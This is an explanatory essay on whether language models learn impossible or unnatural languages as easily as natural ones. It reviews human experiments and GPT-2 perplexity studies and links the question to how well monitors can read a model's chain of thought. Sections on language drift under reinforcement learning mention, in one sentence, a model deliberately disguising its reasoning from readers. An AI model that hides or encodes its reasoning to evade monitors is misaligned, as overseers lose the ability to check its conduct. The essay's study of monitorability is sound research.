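# How readily language models learn unnatural encodings, and what this means for monitoring

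## What counts as an unnatural encoding, and how learning is measured

An encoding is a systematic way of expressing content as a sequence of symbols. English is one example. An unnatural encoding is one unlike the languages people acquire and use. For instance, the sentence "He cleans his very messy bookshelf" can be written with its words reversed: "Bookshelf messy very his cleans he". Another version keeps English word order but removes the verb's ending and puts a singular marker, S, after the next four words: "He clean his very messy bookshelf S". The example comes from *Mission* (2024) by Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues, a set of experiments on small language models. It raises the question of which version a person would learn fastest, and whether a neural network, a program that learns by adjusting a very large number of numerical weights, would learn the same one fastest.

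Tim Hunter, a linguist at the University of California, Los Angeles, said in Quanta Magazine's *Can AI Models Show Us How People Learn?* that putting a marker four words downstream isn't especially complicated, but no human language seems to do it. The altered versions also carry the same information as the original, since anyone who knows the rule can undo it. So if a learner finds one version harder, the difficulty comes from the learner. Researchers call this an inductive bias, a built-in tendency to find some patterns easier to learn than others.

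The recent debate began with a newspaper essay, *The False Promise of ChatGPT*, in which Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull (2023) wrote that language models, the text-predicting networks behind chatbots, "learn humanly possible and humanly impossible languages with equal facility". Noam Chomsky has argued since the late 1950s that people are born with a universal grammar, mental machinery specific to language that limits which languages a child can acquire. On this view, those limits are much of what a theory of language has to explain, so a program that can learn any pattern explains nothing about people, however fluent it becomes. *No Such Thing as a General Learner* (2024) traces the idea of humanly impossible languages to Chomsky's 1991 remark that someone who knew enough about universal grammar could readily design languages beyond the reach of the human language faculty.

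The essay reported no experiment. Chomsky and others who made the claim relied on a single 2020 study by Jeff Mitchell and Jeffrey Bowers, which tested an older type of network. Kallini and colleagues later found that GPT-2, a small model from 2019 with a more modern design, had more trouble with impossible languages than with English. *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (Ziv, Lan and Chemla, 2025) applied much the same method to nine languages and found no systematic difference. Much of the disagreement depends on what "impossible" and "learn" mean.

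The answer also matters to people who oversee AI systems. Leading models now write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they respond. A monitor, which may be a person or another model, reads this text to check what the model is doing. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a report from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes language-model monitors as common practice. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability*, monitoring a model's chain of thought works far better than monitoring only its actions and outputs.

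Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, explain why the chain of thought should be informative. Nearly all leading models are transformers, in which information passes through a fixed series of layers each time the model produces a piece of text. Information can get from a late layer back to an early one only through the text already written, so any sufficiently long series of reasoning steps has to pass through the chain of thought. That text may still be unreadable to anyone else, and Korbak and colleagues concede that a model could in principle give words entirely different meanings. They expect readable reasoning because models learn from human text first and so acquire a "natural language prior". The strength of that prior depends partly on how readily networks learn other encodings.

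Overseers have become less confident since then. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) predicts that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they scale, and Taylor and colleagues report that many of the properties behind monitorability are weakening, some faster than they expected. Strange language is only one possible cause. The OpenAI study tracked two others: how well models reason without writing anything down, and how well they can control the form of what they write. Legibility is narrower than monitorability. It means how well a reader other than the model that wrote a text can follow it. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) treats legibility as one of two aspects of monitorability that researchers can measure easily. The other is coverage, roughly whether the text contains all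 the reasoning that the answer needed.

### Impossible, implausible and merely unattested

An impossible language is an invented language that breaks a rule linguists consider universal in human languages. For example, no known language has a rule that requires counting more than two positions along a sentence (Xu, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2025, *Can Language Models Learn Typologically Implausible Languages?*). English with the late verb marker requires such counting, so it is an impossible language.

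An implausible language breaks a strong tendency but no known law. For example, languages that put the verb before the object, as English does, overwhelmingly have prepositions ("in the house"), and languages that put the verb last tend to have postpositions ("the house in"). English with postpositions would therefore be implausible. The linguist Matthew Dryer listed such pairings in 1992 from a sample of 625 languages.

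Unattested languages, which nobody speaks, include all the impossible ones but also many that people could learn. Ziv and colleagues give a deliberately absurd example, an English in which every sentence is followed by copies of itself. Its absence is weak evidence about what people can learn, because history and the demands of communication also shape which languages exist. *Anything Goes?* (2025) therefore tests unattested but possible languages as a separate category.

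Researchers disagree about what makes a language impossible. The linguist Andrea Moro defined an impossible language in 2016 as one in which a word's position in the sequence can rigidly determine its relations to other words. Ziv and colleagues reserve the term for languages that violate innate biases specific to language, so a linguist who doubts that such biases exist would have to say that no language is impossible in this sense. Kallini and colleagues decline to define the term, noting that linguists do not agree on which properties of language are universal. They instead arrange their test languages along a continuum, from random shuffles of words, which everyone would call impossible, to languages with rules based on counting.

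Reversed English is a borderline case. Reversing a sentence keeps the words of each phrase together, so phrases still nest as they do in English. Kallini and colleagues acknowledge that its syntax may look plausible, and Ziv and colleagues that it does not directly conflict with hierarchical structure. Both teams still class it as impossible, largely because it disrupts how pronouns and similar words refer back to something mentioned earlier.

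The term "unnatural encoding" also covers ciphers and private shorthands, which may change the symbols but leave the grammar alone. An unnatural encoding can still be easy to read, and most English speakers could follow the late-marker sentence at first sight. Text in flawless English, however, would mislead readers if its author had quietly given the words new meanings. Experiments on impossible languages measure how hard an encoding is for a network to learn, not how hard it is for someone else to read, which is what an overseer needs to know.

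### Tokens, surprisal and perplexity

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are often words or parts of words. GPT-2 splits "bookshelf" into "books", "he" and "lf". A rule that counts tokens can therefore put a marker in a different place from a rule that counts words. A marker placed four words after "clean" comes right after "bookshelf", but one placed four tokens after "clean" falls inside the word, between "books" and "he". Kallini and colleagues built both versions.

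At each step the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The surprisal of the token that does come is the negative base-2 logarithm of its probability, measured in bits. A token with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with probability 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits. Perplexity is 2 raised to the average surprisal. If a model gives probability 1/8 to every token in a text, its perplexity is 2³ = 8, the same uncertainty as a choice among eight equally likely options. Lower perplexity means better prediction. A model that gave equal probability to each of the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary that Ziv and colleagues used would have an average surprisal of about 15.6 bits per token and a perplexity of 50,257.

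Experimenters make an invented language with a perturbation, a fixed procedure that turns each sentence of a real corpus into a sentence of the new language. If the perturbation is reversible, each altered sentence is exactly as probable as its original. The surprisals of the tokens in a sentence add up to the negative logarithm of the sentence's probability, so a perfect predictor would have the same total surprisal for both versions. English and its reversibly altered versions are therefore equally hard to predict in principle, a point that Richard Futrell, one of Kallini's co-authors, made to Quanta Magazine.

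Random shuffling makes text harder for any learner to predict. Six different words can be arranged in 720 orders, so choosing an order at random for each sentence can add up to 9.5 bits of unpredictability that no learner could avoid. High perplexity on randomly shuffled text is therefore not evidence that a model is biased towards human language. The informative comparisons use text altered by reversible rules.

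To compare languages, researchers train a fresh copy of the same network on each one and stop at intervals to measure perplexity on sentences it has not seen. The results form a learning curve, and a language counts as easier if its curve falls sooner. Kallini and colleagues used 10,000 test sentences and five training runs per language. Ziv and colleagues measured perplexity every 100 training steps up to 3,000, then summarized each curve by its lowest point and the area beneath it. These two numbers can rank languages differently, because a network may learn a language slowly but still predict it well in the end. Xu and colleagues note that the field has no accepted definition or measure of learnability.

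Perplexity is also a poor measure of whether a model has learned a rule that affects few tokens. Suppose a network cannot predict where the late marker goes, which adds 4 bits of surprisal to a 20-token sentence. The average per token rises by 0.2 bits and the perplexity by 15 percent. If only one sentence in five contains such a marker, perplexity over the whole corpus rises by under 3 percent, and a complete failure to learn the rule could be mistaken for noise. Kallini and colleagues therefore also measured surprisal at the marker itself.

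Perplexity is also hard to compare across models that split text into different tokens, because their scales differ. *Scaling Makes It Possible* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a perplexity gap, the percentage by which a model's perplexity on an altered language exceeds its perplexity on the unaltered one. The three-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, an openly available model from Meta, had a perplexity of 4.40 on English and 5.06 on English with the even-numbered tokens of each sentence moved ahead of the odd-numbered ones. That is a gap of 15 percent, or 0.2 bits per token.

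### How training shapes a model's language

In pretraining, the first stage, developers start with random weights, feed the network an enormous quantity of mostly human text, and adjust the weights so that each actual next token becomes a little more probable. Supervised fine-tuning continues in the same way on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as questions with worked solutions. Both stages train the model to match the wording of its examples and penalize it for phrasing things differently.

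Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, works differently. The model writes its own reasoning and its own answer, an automatic check compares the answer with the correct one, and training makes rewarded outputs more probable. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, consider the simplest case, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else. The expected reward on a question x is then the probability that the model reaches the right answer y, summed over every chain of thought z that it might write on the way:

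π(y | x) = Σ π(y | x, z) · π(z | x)

The reasoning affects this sum only through the answer. A chain of thought in plain English and another in private shorthand receive the same reward if they lead to the right answer equally often.

Language drift is the movement of a model's text away from human usage in the course of training. Sullivan and Koller quantify it with KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. For distributions P and Q the formula is

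D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · log₂ (P(x) / Q(x))

and the order matters. Say that people use two phrasings equally often, while a model uses one of them 1,023 times out of 1,024. The divergence from the people to the model is about 4 bits, and from the model to the people just under 1. Sullivan and Koller put human language first, so their measure grows without limit as the model's probability for some ordinary human phrasing approaches zero.

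That choice means the measure doesn't track legibility. A model that always wrote the same flawless English sentence would count as having drifted very far, while one that produced nonsense half the time and perfectly human text the other half would be at most 1 bit away. The measure suits proofs about what training permits, but nobody can compute it for real text because nobody has the full distribution of human language.

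### Three questions that need separate answers

Chomsky's claim concerns whether a network with no prior training learns an unnatural encoding as fast as a natural one. Experimenters test this by training randomly initialized networks on altered corpora, and the result reflects the inductive bias of the network and its training procedure.

Whether a model that has already learned from human text can learn an unnatural encoding when shown one is a separate question. Jia and colleagues test this by fine-tuning pretrained models on impossible languages. Such a model has already been trained on many passages about bookshelves and messiness, so it mainly has to learn how the new sentences relate to the English it has already learned. It may do this quickly even if the same network would have struggled to learn reversed text from scratch.

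Monitoring depends most directly on a third question, whether training leads a model to an encoding that nobody showed it. A model able to learn a strange code might never come across it, because reinforcement learning can only reward text the model produces, and a model fresh from pretraining seldom produces anything far from human language. Difficulty with the experimenters' codes is also only weak evidence that a model won't develop its own. Reversed English is an arbitrary rule that somebody else picked, whereas a model that drifts can settle on whatever forms its own biases make easy.

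This kind of drift is a by-product of training for another goal, whereas in deliberate concealment a model disguises its reasoning because someone may be reading it.

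## How people learn natural and invented grammars

The claim that networks learn impossible languages as easily as real ones matters only if people find the impossible ones harder to learn. The evidence on people comes from a few small experiments, mostly with adults. In one of the earliest, Smith, Tsimpli and Ouhalla (1993) acted on Chomsky's 1991 remark about designing unlearnable languages by designing such a language and trying to teach it. *Learning the impossible*, their paper on the experiment, opens with the remark.

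### Christopher and Epun

Their pupil, Christopher, was 31 and lived in an institution because he could not look after himself. Yet he could translate passages from about sixteen languages into English aloud, with few mistakes. He scored between 40 and 75 on tests of non-verbal intelligence, where 100 is the average, but his verbal scores were normal. Smith and colleagues took this as a sign that his mental system for language was intact, perhaps enhanced, while his general reasoning was impaired. If they were right, Christopher should learn any humanly possible grammar but struggle with rules that no human language could have, however simple. For comparison, the researchers also taught the invented language to four first-year linguistics students, who could use general reasoning to learn such rules.

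They started Christopher on Berber, a North African language that was new to him. Within minutes, he could change a verb to agree with a masculine subject instead of a feminine one, after seeing only two relevant examples. Nearly every Berber sentence in his lessons put the verb first, but he did so in only one of the first twenty sentences he translated. In the rest he kept the English order, which Berber also allows. He was learning a possible language much as other adults do, with some habits carried over from English.

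The invented language, Epun, had an ordinary grammar at first, with tense prefixes, case endings and verbs that agreed with their subjects. Christopher learned this part well and kept up his Epun over nine months of roughly monthly sessions. He once insisted on speaking it, and asked for words such as "beer" that it didn't have yet.

The researchers then added rules they believed no human language could have. Epun has no word for "not" in ordinary statements. A speaker negates one by moving the verb in front of the subject, so *ho-za ha-panib-oh guv* means "you came yesterday" and *ha-panib-oh ho-za guv* means "you didn't come yesterday". In the past tense, the object moves to the front of the sentence. Both rules refer to grammatical parts of the sentence and require no counting, and both were stated outright in the lesson.

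Christopher still got five of his first eight negative sentences wrong, and all six of the past-tense sentences that had objects. In the next exercise he got four of eight negative sentences wrong, and all seven past-tense sentences. The students made no errors with negation, and only one of them had much trouble with the past tense.

This fits the prediction, but the gap between Christopher's two scores needs another explanation, since both rules were supposed to be impossible. Smith and colleagues pointed out that moving the verb changes the meaning of an Epun sentence, but moving the object adds nothing because a prefix on the verb already marks the past. Christopher had also been spending much of his time on Greek, in which negation comes early in the clause and the verb moves toward it. How useful and familiar each rule was may therefore have mattered as much as any limit on possible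 grammars.

A third rule did require counting. To emphasize a statement, a speaker attaches *nog* to the third word of the clause, whatever that word is. In the Epun for "The man did go yesterday", the marker goes on the verb, but in "Lodon did go yesterday", which has no article, it goes on "yesterday". Christopher usually attached it to the verb or left it out. The four students also failed to learn the rule. They tried one hypothesis after another about what kind of word or phrase the marker belonged to, and all four admitted that it baffled them.

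Agreement produced the least expected result. In Epun, "she and I" takes the verb ending for a feminine "they", and "he and I" takes the ending for a singular "you". Christopher used the first pattern correctly and extended it to "he and I", which he gave the masculine "they" ending. Three of the four students used the "we" ending for both, as a real language would. Christopher, whose general reasoning was weaker, therefore came closer to the impossible rule than most of the students did. Smith and colleagues attributed this to his unusual sensitivity to word endings, but the result is hard to reconcile with a language system that rejects whatever universal grammar forbids.

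Smith and Tsimpli later wrote in *Times Higher Education* that their predictions "were generally borne out" and that Christopher's case supports Chomsky's theory. The original paper was more cautious, describing the results as complex and noting that four students were too few for any statistical comparison. It also warned that "impossible" means impossible according to current theory. Linguists in the 1970s were still debating whether any language put the object first, and such languages turned out to exist.

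### Real and impossible rules in the scanner

Ten years later, in *Broca's area and the language instinct*, Musso, Moro and colleagues (2003) scanned people's brains while they learned such rules. They taught German speakers small samples of Italian or Japanese and used functional MRI, which measures brain activity through changes in blood flow. Some of the rules were real, such as the Italian rule that lets speakers omit the subject. Others used the same vocabulary but depended on the positions of words. One of these impossible rules put the negation after the third word, as if English had "Maria eats the not pear". Another formed a question by reversing the whole statement, and a third made an article agree with the last noun in the sentence.

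The study became famous for its finding about Broca's area, a region in the left frontal lobe that many studies associate with grammar. Activity there increased as participants learned the real rules of Italian and Japanese, but not as they learned the impossible ones.

In *Impossible Languages and the Architecture of Human Grammars*, Moro asks whether the limits on human languages are cultural, conventional, accidental or neurobiological, and calls the imaging results strong evidence that they are neurobiological. In *Embodied syntax* (2023), he argues that the architecture of the brain defines which languages are impossible. Since machines seem to have no such category, he says, it offers an objective way to tell machines from brains. *Large languages, impossible languages and human brains* (2023), which Moro co-wrote, concludes that language models are unsuitable as models of the human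 language faculty.

Futrell and Kyle Mahowald, another of Kallini's co-authors, cite a different result from the same study in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), a reply to critics of their work on language models. Participants learned the impossible Italian about as accurately as the real Italian, and at a similar rate. Futrell and Mahowald conclude that it isn't clear that even humans learn only possible languages, so a network shouldn't have to meet that standard before researchers can learn from it.

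Some summaries of the experiment omit this detail. *Artificial grammar learning*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Cognitive and Brain Sciences, says the experiment showed that people can learn a new language that follows the principles of natural grammar but not one that breaks them. The scans may support a claim about how people learn the two kinds of rule, but they don't show that people fail to learn one of them.

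Moro's reading and Futrell and Mahowald's are compatible as descriptions of the data, since people can reach the same accuracy in different ways, and Broca's area may contribute to only one of them. The scans don't show where the difference comes from. The participants were adults and lifelong users of a language whose rules depend on phrases. Broca's area might respond to such rules because of how it is built, or because long practice has tuned it to them. The Japanese result rules out a narrow version of the second explanation, since Japanese word order is very unlike German. But Japanese grammar also depends on phrases, so a broader version remains possible.

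The choice of measure also affects any comparison with machines. Experiments on networks mostly measure how fast and how well they learn, and on those measures the adults in the scanner did little better with real grammar than with invented rules. Testing whether a network uses the same internal mechanisms for both kinds of rule would be closer to Moro's criterion.

### Why adults may be a poor guide to children

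Chomsky's claim is about the languages a child can acquire, but adults in a laboratory already have a language to translate from. They also know that a lesson contains a rule to find, and they can test guesses deliberately, as the linguistics students did with *nog*. *No Such Thing as a General Learner* points out that neither of the two studies rules out that people learn position-based rules by induction, working out a pattern from examples as they would in any puzzle. So an adult's success doesn't show that a child would acquire the rule in the ordinary way. Children may also notice patterns that adults overlook, so an adult's failure doesn't show that a child would fail.

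Because nobody can raise a child on an impossible language, researchers instead teach children a small invented language that breaks a common tendency and watch what they do with it. In *Harmonic biases in child learners*, Culbertson and Newport (2015) did this with 48 English-speaking children aged six and seven. They studied harmony, the tendency of languages to put the noun on the same side of its modifiers. English is harmonic because both adjectives and numerals come before the noun ("red birds", "two birds"). Almost 80 percent of the languages in a large database put the noun either before both or after both. Only 4 percent put adjectives before the noun and numerals after it ("red birds", "birds two").

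Over two 25-minute sessions, a cartoon alien taught each child two-word phrases made from four nouns, three adjectives and three numerals. For each kind of modifier, the alien used one word order in 75 percent of phrases and the opposite order in the rest, varying unpredictably between them. The two majority orders were harmonic for half the children and conflicted for the other half. The children then described pictures, and nobody corrected their word order.

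Forty of the 47 children with a clear preference settled on a harmonic pattern, including most of those who had mainly been taught a non-harmonic one. They usually did this by moving the numerals to the side where the adjectives tended to stand. They used their chosen order about 85 percent of the time, so their version of the language was more regular than the alien's. Adults in an earlier version of the experiment had also favored harmonic patterns, but stayed closer to what they heard. Culbertson and Newport suggest that adults' experience and greater mental capacity may weaken the effect of such biases.

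Some details suggest that the children were not simply copying English, which is itself harmonic. Several children whose lessons mostly followed the English pattern switched to putting the noun first in both kinds of phrase, and none switched the other way. *A Simple Explanation for Harmonic Word Order* also notes that the preference for harmonic order appears in people whose native language mixes the two orders. But it argues that the experiments fit a frequency-based explanation, so the preference need not come from a mechanism specific to language.

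Whatever its source, this bias is a matter of degree. Children do learn languages that mix the orders, such as French. The preference appears when the input is inconsistent and leaves the learner a choice. Even so, it could have large effects over time, because computer models suggest that a slight preference can grow as each generation learns from the last. In the terms used for invented languages, Culbertson and Newport tested implausible patterns, so their results don't show what a child would do with an impossible one.

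### The same invented languages for people and networks

All of these experiments compare people with other people. Galke, Ram and Raviv (2023), in *What makes a language easy to deep-learn?*, gave people and networks the same ten miniature languages, which groups of volunteers had invented while playing a communication game. Each language had 23 labels for scenes in which one of four shapes moved in some direction. In the least regular languages, a learner had to memorize every label separately. The same shape might be *kuim* when it moved in one direction and *goom* when it moved in another. In the most regular languages, the labels shared parts, as in *fest-ii* and *fest-ui*.

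The researchers measured each language's regularity by correlating differences in meaning with differences in spelling across all pairs of scenes. A score near 1 means similar scenes have similar names, and a score near 0 means spelling is unrelated to meaning. The ten languages scored from 0.09 to 0.85.

In an earlier study, a hundred adults had learned these languages, ten per language. Galke and colleagues trained 1,000 small recurrent networks on the same languages, starting from random weights. Recurrent networks are an older design that reads a sequence one symbol at a time. The researchers also tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5, a large pretrained model, by putting all 23 examples in its prompt and asking for one more label.

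People, GPT-3.5 and recurrent networks all did better with more regular languages, most clearly when they had to name a new scene. For one new scene in a fairly regular language, a person and GPT-3.5 both produced *muif-i*, and a recurrent network produced *muif-a*. For a new scene in one of the least regular languages, their answers were *kokoke*, *tik-tik* and *seefe*. The recurrent networks had not learned any language before, so their advantage with regular languages can't come from knowing English.

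People and networks differed in how well they remembered labels. When asked for labels they had already studied, people got 33 percent wrong, the recurrent networks 14 percent and GPT-3.5 7 percent. The recurrent networks are more informative than GPT-3.5, which had the right answer in its prompt and needed only to copy it. With enough training, the recurrent networks learned even the least regular languages fairly well. As training continued, regularity helped them less in memorizing labels and more in naming new scenes.

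A network can therefore become fluent in a code with little pattern by largely memorizing it. Such a code is less legible to people, who would need to see all of it, whereas someone who has seen part of a regular code can often guess the rest and will tend to guess as the network does. However, none of the ten languages was impossible in the linguists' sense, since people had invented them all.

### The human baseline

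The only rule in these studies that nobody who tried it learned was the one that puts Epun's emphatic marker on the third word. Yet the German speakers in the scanner learned to place a negation after the third word, which requires the same counting. The Epun learners probably had trouble finding the rule. A marker attached to a word seems related to that word, and linguistics students in particular would look for a grammatical reason. Smith and colleagues suspected that students who knew less linguistics might have done better.

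People reading a model's drifted text may fail to guess a counting rule from examples but still be able to apply it once somebody states it. Adults managed Epun's verb-first negation and the reversed questions in impossible Italian, apparently by treating them as puzzles. None of these experiments measured how quickly or reliably people could read long passages that follow such rules, which is closer to what a monitor has to do.

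The failures come from five people, one of whom had a very unusual mind. The brain data come from adults learning a handful of rules, and the children heard only two-word phrases. A network with random weights is more like an infant than like any of these learners. Researchers can train such a network on an impossible language from the start, but they have no infant raised on one to compare it with.

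## Small networks trained on altered English

Researchers can train a network, starting from random weights, on millions of sentences in an impossible language, far more than Christopher or the volunteers in the scanner saw. Two experiments of this kind, published in 2020 and 2024, dominate the debate. They have one altered language in common but led to opposite conclusions.

### Recurrent networks and verb agreement

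Mitchell and Bowers (2020) provided the evidence behind the phrase "equal facility" in *Priorless Recurrent Networks Learn Curiously*. They trained a recurrent network on about 90 million words of English Wikipedia, and fresh copies on three altered versions of the same text. In each altered version, the sentence is ordinary English up to a randomly placed marker (written # below), and the alteration begins after it.

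In the reversed version, the words after the "#" run backward, so "The man whose dog barks likes apples" becomes "The man whose dog # apples likes barks". In the repeated version, a randomly chosen word appears 23 times before the sentence resumes. The shuffled version is a cipher with a codebook as large as the vocabulary. It keeps English grammar but replaces each word after the "#" with another from a fixed random list, so the same sentence becomes "The man whose dog # and copy Simpson".

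Mitchell and Bowers then tested whether each network could make a verb agree with its subject. They gave it the text before the verb and checked whether it gave a higher probability to the correct form, such as "barks", than to the incorrect "bark". In the altered sentences, the marker always came between the subject and the verb, so the network had to carry information about the subject across it. The repeated version was especially awkward because the repeated word was the wrong form of the verb. After "The dog #" and 23 copies of "bark", the network had to give "barks" a higher probability than "bark".

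The networks trained on English and on the reversed version both chose correctly 79.3 percent of the time. Accuracy was 75.6 percent for the cipher and 73.2 percent for the repeated version. None of the differences was statistically significant. Mitchell and Bowers concluded that the network had no bias toward the kinds of grammar found in human languages.

The experiment could easily have missed such a bias. The researchers ran the training only four or five times per language, and the 6-point drop for the repeated version has a standard error of about 5 points. The networks also went through their training text 40 times before the test, so the final accuracies could have matched even if one language had taken twice as long to learn as another. And since every altered sentence began in normal English, each network had plenty of ordinary grammar to learn from.

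Mitchell and Bowers also examined whether the network used the same weights for ordinary and reversed sentences. For each sentence, they calculated how a small change in each weight would shift the network's preference between the singular and plural verb. Two sentences have a similarity score near 1 if they depend on the same weights in the same way, and near 0 if they depend on unrelated weights. Pairs of different English sentences mostly scored around 0, but an English sentence and its own part-reversed version scored about 0.7. Mitchell and Bowers acknowledged that some of that similarity comes from the shared verb, but they still took it as a sign that the network learns differently from people, whose brains seem to handle real and invented rules in different ways.

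### One sentence under ten rules

Kallini and colleagues used a different network and a different measure. They trained GPT-2 small, a transformer, on BabyLM, a collection of about 100 million words meant to approximate what an English-speaking child encounters. They built twelve impossible languages and three controls, and trained five networks on each, varying the starting weights and the order of the training text. Each run lasted 3,000 steps, or ten to twelve passes through the corpus.

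The table below shows the main rules applied to "He cleans his very messy bookshelf." Spaces separate the tokens, so "bookshelf" appears as "books he lf".

| Language | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle control | No change | He cleans his very messy books he lf . |
| Random shuffle | A new random order for every sentence | cleans his He messy . he very lf books |
| Length-based shuffle | One fixed, arbitrary order for each sentence length | He messy . lf his very books cleans he |
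| Local shuffle | One fixed order within each group of three tokens | his He cleans books very messy . he lf |
| Even-odd shuffle | Every other token, starting with the first, then the rest | He his messy he . cleans very books lf |
| Reverse control | A marker, R, at a random point | He cleans his very messy books R he lf . |
| Partial reverse | Everything after R runs backward | He cleans his very messy books R . lf he |
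| Full reverse | The whole sentence runs backward | . lf he R books messy very his cleans He |
| Hop control | A number marker right after the verb | He clean S his very messy books he lf . |
| Token hop | The marker comes four tokens after the verb | He clean his very messy books S he lf . |
| Word hop | The marker comes four words after the verb | He clean his very messy books he lf S . |

The length-based shuffle had three versions with different arbitrary orders, and the local shuffle had three versions with groups of three, five or ten tokens. Mitchell and Bowers had used the partial reverse rule.

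The controls make the comparisons fair. A randomly placed R makes text harder to predict in any language, so Kallini and colleagues put it in the control as well, at the same places. The hop control has the same singular and plural markers, S and P, as the hop languages. The researchers also removed from all three hop corpora any sentence whose verb came too close to the end for a marker to hop four places.

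### How large the gaps are

The learning curves separated after about 500 steps. Among the shuffles, random order gave the highest perplexity, followed by the length-based orders and then the local shuffles, whose perplexity fell as the groups got smaller. The even-odd shuffle and the local shuffle in groups of three came closest to English, which had the lowest perplexity throughout. The reverse languages were much closer to their control, and Kallini and colleagues called the differences between the hop languages and their control "quite minimal".

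They published these results as curves. Jia and colleagues later applied seven of the same rules to GPT-2 and reported numerical results. The table gives each language's perplexity gap over its control, and the last column converts that gap into bits.

| Language | Perplexity gap | Extra bits per token |
|---|---|---|
| Full reverse | 1% | 0.02 |
| Token hop | 8% | 0.11 |
| Partial reverse | 10% | 0.14 |
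| Even-odd shuffle | 30% | 0.38 |
| Word hop | 33% | 0.41 |
| Length-based shuffle | 58% | 0.66 |
| Random shuffle | 84% | 0.88 |

The network predicts fully reversed English almost as well as normal English. The penalty is about a sixth of a bit over a ten-token sentence. The token-hop penalty is also small compared with the ordinary variation between languages. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) reports that even the hop control for English was harder for GPT-2 than token-hop Italian or Russian.

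Word hop shows a gap of 0.41 bits per token, which is large for a rule that only moves a marker, whereas Kallini and colleagues found almost no gap in the earlier study. The studies also differ on which reverse language is harder, since partial reverse was slightly easier than full reverse in the earlier one. The reasons are unclear, and these disagreements are grounds for caution about small differences between these languages.

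Papadopoulos, Wenger and Hongler (2024) measured reversal more carefully in *Arrows of Time for Large Language Models*. They trained a larger GPT-2, with about 405 million weights, to predict English either forward or backward. Its perplexity was about 2 percent higher when predicting backward. They point out that in 1951 the information theorist Claude Shannon asked people to guess the next or the previous letter of a text. His subjects found guessing backward much harder, but scored only slightly worse.

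The gap for reversal in Kallini and colleagues' results may be partly an artifact. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2025) note in *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models* that the study left out the special token that normally marks the start of a text. Without it, a network isn't scored on the first token it reads. That token is hard to predict in ordinary English, where it is the opening word and could be almost anything, but easy to predict in reversed English, where it is usually a full stop. Leaving it out of the score would therefore tend to make reversed English look harder than it is.

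These results also explain most of the apparent conflict with Mitchell and Bowers. Their network did exactly as well on one altered language as on English, and GPT-2 learned that language nearly as well as its control. The sharp differences appeared in languages that Mitchell and Bowers hadn't tried.

### What the network does with a counting rule

For the hop languages, surprisal at the marker is more informative than average perplexity. Kallini and colleagues measured this surprisal in 10,000 test sentences. It was lowest in the hop control throughout training, higher in token hop and highest in word hop.

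The researchers also tested how the networks reacted to a missing marker. In the hop control, "He clean" should lead to S, so a network that has learned the rule should assign "his" a high surprisal there. They subtracted the surprisal of the marker from the surprisal of the word that would follow if the marker were left out. The difference was again largest for the control and smallest for word hop. All three networks had learned to predict the marker in the right place, though the two that had to count predicted it less strongly. Counting tokens was easier than counting words, presumably because GPT-2 takes tokens as input and has to infer where words begin and end.

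The last experiment traced how the networks predict S or P. The researchers gave a network two sentence openings that differed only in whether the subject was singular or plural. They then copied the network's internal state at one layer and one token from the plural run into the singular run. If the network now predicted P as more likely than S, the copied state must have carried the information about number. By repeating this for each layer and position, they could follow that information through the network.

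In all three languages, the information stayed at the subject through roughly the first three of GPT-2's twelve layers, then moved to the last token before the marker. That token is the verb in the hop control and comes several tokens after the verb in the other two languages. The control network learned this solution sooner, and by about step 1,500 copied states changed its choice almost every time. Kallini and colleagues describe the result as a natural, modular solution to an unnatural rule. They also trained simple classifiers to identify noun phrases, verb phrases and other phrases from the networks' internal states, and found no clear differences between the reverse and hop languages and their controls.

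Moro's criterion for whether a rule is unnatural for a learner is whether the learner handles it with different mechanisms. By that criterion, counting rules don't seem unnatural for GPT-2. It learns them more slowly and applies them with less certainty, but it seems to use the same mechanisms as for the other rules. Mitchell and Bowers had found something similar in the weights of their recurrent network.

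### Are the hard languages just more random?

Bowers and Mitchell (2025), in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, argue that Kallini and colleagues' results support Chomsky after all. They say only two of the languages were clearly harder to learn than English, and both for uninteresting reasons. The random shuffle has no structure to learn, and the length-based shuffle amounts to a different random language for each sentence length. *Large language models are not about natural language* (2025) repeats the point about random shuffling and adds that computational complexity could explain any remaining differences.

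How much of a gap randomness can explain is a matter of arithmetic. Take a sentence X of n different tokens and put them in an order chosen at random, with all n! orders equally likely. Call the result Y. Write H for the average number of bits needed to specify something. The original sentence and the random order are independent, so specifying both takes H(X) + log₂(n!) bits. Someone could also specify them by giving the shuffled sentence and then whatever else is needed to recover the original, which takes H(Y) + H(X|Y) bits. The two totals must be equal, so

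H(Y) = H(X) + log₂(n!) − H(X|Y)

The last term can't be negative, so shuffling adds at most log₂(n!) bits. It adds less when the words alone leave the original order in doubt. The words of "dog bites man" have six possible orders, so the limit is 2.6 bits. If a reader of the shuffled version knows the original was either "dog bites man" or "man bites dog", and both are equally likely, the shuffle adds only 1.6 bits. Repeated tokens also lower the limit, because swapping two identical tokens doesn't change the text.

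Ten different tokens can be arranged in 3,628,800 orders, so shuffling them at random can add at most about 21.8 bits, or 2.2 per token. That is enough to multiply perplexity by 4.5. This is a reasonable guide to the BabyLM corpus, where sentences average about ten words. GPT-2's penalty for the random shuffle, 0.88 bits per token, is well below that limit, so randomness could account for all of it. Bowers and Mitchell are right that we can learn little about the network's biases from this language.

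By contrast, if the reordering is fixed and everyone knows the rule, the order takes no bits to specify and the altered sentence determines the original. Both extra terms are then zero, so H(Y) = H(X). Luo and colleagues prove that the perplexity of a perfect predictor is also unchanged.

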